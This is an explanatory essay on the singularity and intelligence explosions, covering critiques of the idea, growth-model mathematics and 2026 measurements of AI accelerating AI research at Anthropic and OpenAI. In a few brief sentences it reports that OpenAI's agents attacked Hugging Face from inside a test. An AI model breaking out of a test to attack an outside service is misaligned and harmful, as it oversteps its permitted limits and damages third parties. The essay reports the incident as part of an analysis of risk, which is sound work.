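oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that gradual effects would not make AI a normal technology. The framework has a more specific weakness too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when companies develop it. But an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. The slowness of institutions is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, and much weaker evidence against an explosion inside a few companies.

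### The charge of religion

In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray places Kurzweil in a long line of people who hoped that science would defeat death. In other books he argues that modern political movements took over the Christian myth of an apocalypse, in which one upheaval ends history and removes its evils. The singularity story likewise has an approaching date, a sudden transformation and a promise of eternal life. Kurzweil has played along with the comparison. Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

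Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, is more concerned with how the belief changes people's behaviour. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) he argues that people who expect machines to become minds lower their own standards until the machines seem intelligent, and forget the human authors whose work the machines rearrange. He wants those authors to be credited and paid. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) raises a related worry, that institutions will act as if the singularity had already come and hand important decisions to systems that are still unreliable. This could happen whether or not a singularity is possible.

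Other sceptics see the singularity as an ideology that serves particular interests. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the race to build human-level AI grew out of related movements, including transhumanism, belief in the singularity, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In *Whose Singularity?* (2021), Davis argues that the hope of a singularity drives the pursuit of general AI and helps make corporations the main authority in society.

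None of this shows that an intelligence explosion will not happen. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they resembled the biblical creation, but measurements of radiation left over from the early universe later supported Lemaître. Similarly, whether r is above 1 does not depend on what Kurzweil hopes for or on which books inspired the founders of AI companies.

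The origin of a belief matters when the belief is offered as evidence. If people would expect a singularity whatever the facts were, because it consoles them or attracts investors, their confidence is weak evidence for one. Kurzweil's talk of destiny deserves this suspicion, since no measurement could contradict it, but a forecast about the speed of AI research can be checked. The political criticism remains important even if the forecast is right, because it concerns who would benefit and who decides. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation puts pressure on companies and states to get there first, so the technology could arrive sooner and be built with less care.

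### How researchers divide

In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control, though it recommended more research. Thorstad quotes its complaint about a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". In September 2026 Horvitz put his name to the warning by Chan and colleagues. He had studied the sceptics' arguments more closely than most, though one person's change of mind is weak evidence.

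Surveys show that AI researchers have been evenly split for years on whether AI could greatly speed up technological progress. For a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had presented papers at two large machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. One question described an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, 12 per cent of respondents chose "quite likely", 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent about an even chance, 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". When the same team surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the balance had hardly changed, with slightly more than half giving the argument at least an even chance.

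The best source on the reasons behind such answers is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team found the researchers through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations.

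Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release a model that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use.

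Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. A professor said that academics learn to criticise, and a doctoral student added that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Believers are also more likely to join such companies. These pressures push the two groups towards opposite views, so neither group's confidence is a safe guide.

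The interviews cannot show how common each opinion is. Nearly nine in ten of those invited did not take part, and recruiting through papers on self-improvement favours people who already think the subject worth their time. One author devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful as a record of what would change researchers' minds. Twenty-two participants discussed such evidence or the milestones they expected to see, most often in programming. One professor wanted an AI system to write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and several others were waiting for systems that could work alone on a 40-hour project.

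## Can progress that feeds on itself become infinitely fast?

The 1960 forecast of an infinite world population came from a curve that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that humans were an exception, because people can communicate and cooperate, and that a larger human population would grow at a higher percentage rate. Their best fit was

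population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99

The years left run down to zero on 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years.

The forecast did well for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that the population was still ahead in 1994, half-way to the forecast date. It fell behind the forecast only around 2000. For 2020 the formula gave almost 27 billion people, but fewer than 8 billion were alive.

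*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of any limit on resources in the model. But population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because food ran out. The growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, while the formula required 3.7 per cent by 2000.

A curve can therefore match 2,000 years of data, keep matching for another third of a century, and then fail when whatever drove the growth stops working. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as population growth was for much of history. For AI, how well a curve fits past data matters less than whether each step in the feedback loop will keep working.

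### One equation, three kinds of growth

Many models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as

dA/dt = k × A^r

A measures how capable AI is, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress.

| Exponent | Effect on the speed of progress when A doubles | Growth of A over time |
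|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A straight line |
| 1/2 | Rises by 41 per cent | In proportion to the square of time |
| 1 | Doubles | Exponential |
| 2 | Quadruples | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

Below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. At exactly 1 that rate stays constant. Above 1 it keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a date that follows from the starting growth rate:

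time to infinity = 1 ÷ ((exponent − 1) × starting growth rate)

Even with an exponent above 1, the date can be far away. If A starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, it reaches infinity in ten years with an exponent of 2 (roughly the one in von Foerster's population model) and in a century with an exponent of 1.1.

### The r that researchers estimate

Published estimates of r for AI research refer to a different number, the returns to research effort. The shared letter invites confusion, especially as both numbers have their threshold at 1. Chan and colleagues derive the returns to research effort from an equation that economists use for innovation:

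dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is now the quality of AI software, and E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. Doubling the labour multiplies this rate by 2^λ. Doubling the software quality divides it by 2^β, because the easier improvements have already been made. So λ measures the returns to labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

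Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Each doubling of A then also doubles E, and the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^λ ÷ 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ ÷ β

is above 1. The exponent in Ord's equation is then 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, r is 2 but the exponent is only 1.3.

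Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce grew, the extra labour must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. r then equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes from this comparison that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

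The answer depends heavily on which estimates are used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates in which software efficiency at the largest scales rises 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies grow two- to threefold. The slowest efficiency growth and the fastest staff growth give an r of 0.8, while the fastest efficiency growth and the slowest staff growth give 3.3.

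Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies wholly above 1.

Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day and that the difficulty of finding new ideas is the only obstacle.

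A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. Most modellers assume that λ cannot exceed 1, because a second team of researchers will duplicate some of the first team's work and so at best doubles the output. The same r can also produce different speeds. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β has to be 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

Several other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Companies were buying far more computing power during the years that the data cover, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from bigger machines, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by who had published in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. The estimates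 also measure the cost of training a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and they want companies to run experiments.

### Two dates at infinity

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion in which computer speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another half a year, and so on. Yudkowsky's later sequence has the same timing. The total time for all the doublings, T, is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, in years. Half of T is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which is the same sum without its first term. So T/2 = T − 2, and T is 4 years.

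If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, infinitely many doublings take the length of the first divided by 1 − q. With Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would become infinitely fast after 19 months. The speed-up would go from tenfold to infinite in less than two months, so the last stretch of the curve isn't credible as a literal prediction.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the same average estimates, which make the exponent 1.39. They start from a growth rate of 0.154 a month, the rate at which software would double in 4.5 months if growth did not speed up. Infinity then arrives after

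1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

The date falls before the 19-month mark because growth accelerates from the start, so even the first doubling takes less than four months. Li and colleagues say these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

Their own work shows that a single date means little. If improvements arrive at random moments and each raises capability by 1 per cent, the randomness averages out, and 90 per cent of possible dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles capability instead, the range widens to 10–32 months. Uncertainty about r matters even more. With one plausible spread of values, r has a 74 per cent chance of exceeding 1. When it does, the median wait is about 17 months, but 15 per cent of those cases take more than five years.

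Li and colleagues also ask what would happen if a company moved some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the infinite point. If the company moved half of them, the wait would be about 2.6 times as long. To remove the infinite point and make growth exponential instead, the share would have to rise with capability, to 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable.

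### Every round takes time

In all these equations, each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round, from one AI system to its improved successor, the generation time.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows by A² at the end of each month. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes ten trillion after six months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at the end of every month. If A grows continuously under the same rule, dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at the end of the first month, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

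Ord proves that an infinite point requires two things. First, the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over such sequences. Second, the gains must add up without limit, though each can be tiny.

| Months taken by round n | Gain in each round | Infinite point? |
|---|---|---|
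| 1 | A² | No |
| 1/n | A multiplied by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | 1/n | Yes, after about 101 months |
| 1/n² | 1 | Yes, after about 1.6 months |

If successive rounds of improvement take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, the total time grows without limit. The third and fourth rounds together take more than half a month, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. If the times shrink slightly faster, the total is finite, and progress can become infinite within that time even if each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

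Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He therefore expects any explosion to be faster than exponential for a while without heading for infinity. Similarly, Li and colleagues prove that if improvements take a fixed time to reach the research workforce, however short, no infinite point occurs for any value of r.

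Growth of this kind can still be extreme. Suppose A squares itself in each equal period, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This growth is doubly exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing, and never reaches infinity. As Ord notes, Kurzweil defended his preference for such growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing that it was hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

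Ord's result also means that a rising growth rate does not always lead to infinite capability. If AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, in many economists' models this would be the start of a hyperbola. But if the rate simply kept rising by ten points a month, capability would never become infinite. Ord adds that safety does not depend on the distinction, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

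### What could slow the loop

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far better thinking can replace computing power for experiments. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1 per cent change in relative prices leads companies to change their computing per researcher by more than 1 per cent, the two inputs are substitutes, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If the response is smaller, computing power becomes a bottleneck, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

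Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first measured raw computing power and gave a response of 2.58 per cent, so the inputs were good substitutes. The second allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. In that case, cheaper chips do not buy more experiments, because each experiment needs more chips. The response in this version was about zero, and an explosion looked implausible.

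Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company and year, which were too few to tell which version was right. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort their result if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

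A bottleneck that stops progress from becoming infinitely fast may still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that under one assumption about how the inputs combine, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days.

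Tasks that AI cannot do might hold back the rest of the work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which AI speeds up research and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks evenly across the economy would be enough for explosive growth.

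Both figures assume that plenty of output from automated tasks can make up for a shortage in the others. If it can't, human work becomes the bottleneck and the extra growth fades, unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. According to the column, an economy only just past the threshold might need many decades to reach the infinite point.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates whether AI is taking over research tasks quickly enough for an intelligence explosion. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with given computing power. More copies of an AI system do not help with a task that none of them can do, and a system that can do every task gains little if it has to spread the same few chips across all of them. An explosion therefore requires the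 returns to each kind of progress to exceed 1.

His model also shows how much the tasks left to humans matter. If AI provides unlimited labour for half of all research tasks, research capacity rises about sixfold, with the value he uses for how well one task can substitute for another. If AI does so for nine-tenths of the tasks, capacity rises about 370-fold, partly because all the human researchers can move to the remaining tenth.

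Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, which corresponds most closely to r, he gets 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. The speed of efficiency gains accounted for most of the uncertainty that he could trace to a single cause. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so the 49 per cent is not an overall probability. A shortage of computing power for either would make an explosion less likely.

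Progress could also accelerate only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on improving the other step. They roughly estimate that the whole feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

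Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by having a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much AI research suits this method, because a computer can quickly check whether a change makes a program faster. Biology suits it less, because living cells limit how fast an experiment can run. An explosion in AI research might therefore happen despite the shortage of data, while the shortage leaves AI much less superhuman in other fields.

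The last friction is the training run, which can take three months or more and so slows each generation. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, and better methods make training quicker. If runs started at three months and each was a quarter shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into one year. But if no run can take less than a week, the shortening stops with the tenth run, after about eleven months. From then on there are 52 rounds a year, and if each still improves the software by 20 per cent, the software becomes about 13,000 times better every year. The minimum length of a run keeps progress from becoming infinitely fast, but only harder problems or a shortage of computing power or data would make such growth manageable.

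### Why no modeller expects infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite. Chan and colleagues say their equations break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast. When an equation reaches infinity at a particular date, modellers treat this as physicists often do, as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then.

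A few measures could become infinite without anything strange happening. Engineers rate machines by the average time between failures, which is infinite for a machine that never fails. An AI system that became perfectly reliable at a set of office tasks would have an infinite score on this measure, but it might still be unable to make a scientific discovery.

Ord expects the growth of intelligence itself to level off, and he lists several possible ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program for the same chip. A higher ceiling is the energy available from the solar system's only star. An intelligence explosion might also stall well below all of these ceilings because of a flaw in the system that started it. The equations contain no ceiling, so nobody can use them to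 predict how high AI capability would rise before it levelled off.

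## Has it begun? The claims of 2026 and the measurements

In the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies said the singularity had arrived or was near. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman of OpenAI said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, days after his company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had posted "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a message about recent advances. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Musk had been arguing this since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential".

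These men are describing different things. Musk's stated reason, that AI is "already superhuman at many things", comes closest to the arrival of superintelligence, but a superintelligence exceeds the best humans at practically everything, which is a much higher standard. Hassabis's foothills metaphor puts the main climb in the future, so it would fit an intelligence explosion that has not yet started. Amodei's phrase describes growth at a constant percentage rate, which needs no singularity. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. This version is the easiest to test because it requires only that AI is making AI research faster, not that each gain sets off a larger one.

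### Altman's gradual singularity

Altman has developed his version further than the others. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side", and said one meaning was that nobody can know when the critical moment happens. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* expands on this and also says humanity is "past the event horizon", which is a claim about whether we can turn back, not about speed.

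Altman's essay argues that people living through a singularity would never see a sudden break. From any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks vertical and the path behind looks flat. People would notice a series of new abilities, each astonishing at first and soon taken for granted. Those amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon ask when it will write a good novel. The essay also describes several loops that reinforce one another. AI makes scientists more productive, including those who work on AI. Its revenue pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots. Altman calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but concedes that people still run the process.

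If he is right, daily life feeling normal is not evidence against a singularity. He also made testable forecasts, including that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new insights, and it did. In September OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October, according to Li and colleagues, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Many but not all of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check.

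Kelly's objection to Kurzweil's chart also applies to the argument from the curve, because an engineer could have made the same argument in 1976. The difference in 2026 is that AI has begun, in an early form, to help improve AI. Measurements are needed to tell whether this has begun to matter.

### The objections

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity". He tries several definitions and finds that none fits. He argues that AI has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off, and that Kurzweil's merger has not happened, because nobody has merged with a machine. Nor does he think current AI is Good's ultraintelligent machine, since it could manage at most two of ten expert-level feats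 that he had listed for a bet 18 months earlier.

He is right about the strong definitions, but he does not test the weaker one, that AI has started to speed up its own development. He also points out that some employers have begun to hire again after expecting AI to replace staff. That is evidence about how useful AI is to ordinary companies, whose use of it may lag years behind its use inside an AI laboratory.

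Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney give a more technical rebuttal in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They use Vinge's definition, which requires machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and improve itself repeatedly, and argue that today's systems do neither. A language model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. A better model needs another training run, which people start, with new data and thousands of chips. They also hold that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could surpass humans.

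The first point is true but proves less than they suggest. Good's machine designed a better machine rather than rewriting its own mind, and a model with fixed settings can help to do that. Their better observation is that people still start and steer every round, which separates the present loop from one that runs by itself. The second point doesn't rule out the loop either, since a system needs only to be good at AI research to speed it up.

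Altman and Musk also have a financial incentive to exaggerate, since they sell AI, and Marcus remarks that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. If they would announce a singularity whether or not one had begun, their announcements are not evidence of one. But a company that has promised extra precautions once research speeds up enough has a reason to describe the speed-up modestly. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the confidential version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. Outside evaluators who read the confidential version calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

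### Longer tasks and steeper curves

The best-known measurement of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. On METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

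This is extremely fast, but Kurzweil's school would predict steady exponential growth, and such growth alone is not evidence that AI is driving the trend.

Independent checks support the growth rate more than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the doubling time was the same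 before and after the horizon reached 30 minutes, the models' underlying ability must have grown faster afterwards.

Progress has sped up on other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight growth curves to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and a pair of straight lines predicted these best, with one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

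That acceleration came from a new way to train and run models, which researchers introduced around 2024. A single human idea can therefore make the curve steeper, and an observer who saw only the curve could mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the research AI does

Some AI companies now publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

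A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, staff messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI counted as leading a task when it did most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

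The obvious weakness is that Claude was judging Claude. The rise from February to August also covers too short a period to extrapolate far. The writer Benjamin Todd did extrapolate it, in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the last tasks to be automated may be harder than the first quarter.

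The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the old time, a speed-up by a factor of only 1.35. Larger gains would have to come from the tasks on which people and AI work together.

Counts of output mislead in the other direction, by overstating productivity. A typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to Li and colleagues, by mid-August OpenAI measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in its research organisation. If an agent achieved as much in a day as a person, research labour would have quadrupled. Nobody has shown that agents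 achieve that much, and OpenAI was also adding computing power over the same period.

Surveying staff doesn't solve the problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on an employee survey, because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

### Twice the pace at one company

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, and METR took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about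 twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

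*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and is moving at twice its old pace with it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

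Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The remaining evidence is a chart with few points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that it also fits a smaller acceleration, in which one unusually large model, Mythos, brought a sudden jump and progress then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

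The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

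So the singularity has probably begun by Axios's definition, at least at Anthropic, but not if it means an intelligence explosion. Twice the old pace yields two years of progress in one, while an explosion would fit years of progress into months, and the pace would have to keep rising.

### Where automated researchers fall short

AI does less well on the parts of research that call for judgement, and few tests cover them. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) rank the work from engineering up through running experiments and having ideas to choosing the direction of research. They knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. A realistic test would need the code and records of real projects, but companies keep theirs secret, and models may already have seen public ones in training.

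Newsroom America reports that METR has since tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

AI can write hundreds of mathematical papers and still fail at choosing research directions because proofs are easier to check. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so developers can train a model on the attempts that succeed. Nobody can check a research direction that way, and whether it was a good one may become clear only after months of expensive experiments.

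Everyday work inside the companies is also harder to hand over to AI than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. The two kinds of horizon measure different things, since real tasks come with vague instructions and depend on other people. The gap therefore shows that it is risky to treat a benchmark time horizon as the amount of research that AI can do unsupervised, but not that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

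Using AI to write code does not always save time. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed software developers down in some cases. But they think researchers at AI companies are better placed to save time, because those researchers know the models' strengths and can choose suitable tasks. One researcher told them that on well-chosen tasks AI did in half an hour what would have taken him hours.

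These shortcomings are compatible with METR's estimate of the speed-up. People at Anthropic still decide which directions to pursue, and AI does more of the resulting work. A company can double its pace that way, but to go much further, AI would also have to get better at choosing directions.

### What would tell the two kinds of growth apart

Toner and colleagues drew on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They describe four possible courses for the automation of AI research:

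- Explosion: AI takes over a growing share of research, which speeds up progress on automating what is left, until the gain reaches a hundredfold or a thousandfold.
- Fizzle: AI takes over a growing share, but each round of research yields less and capabilities level off early.
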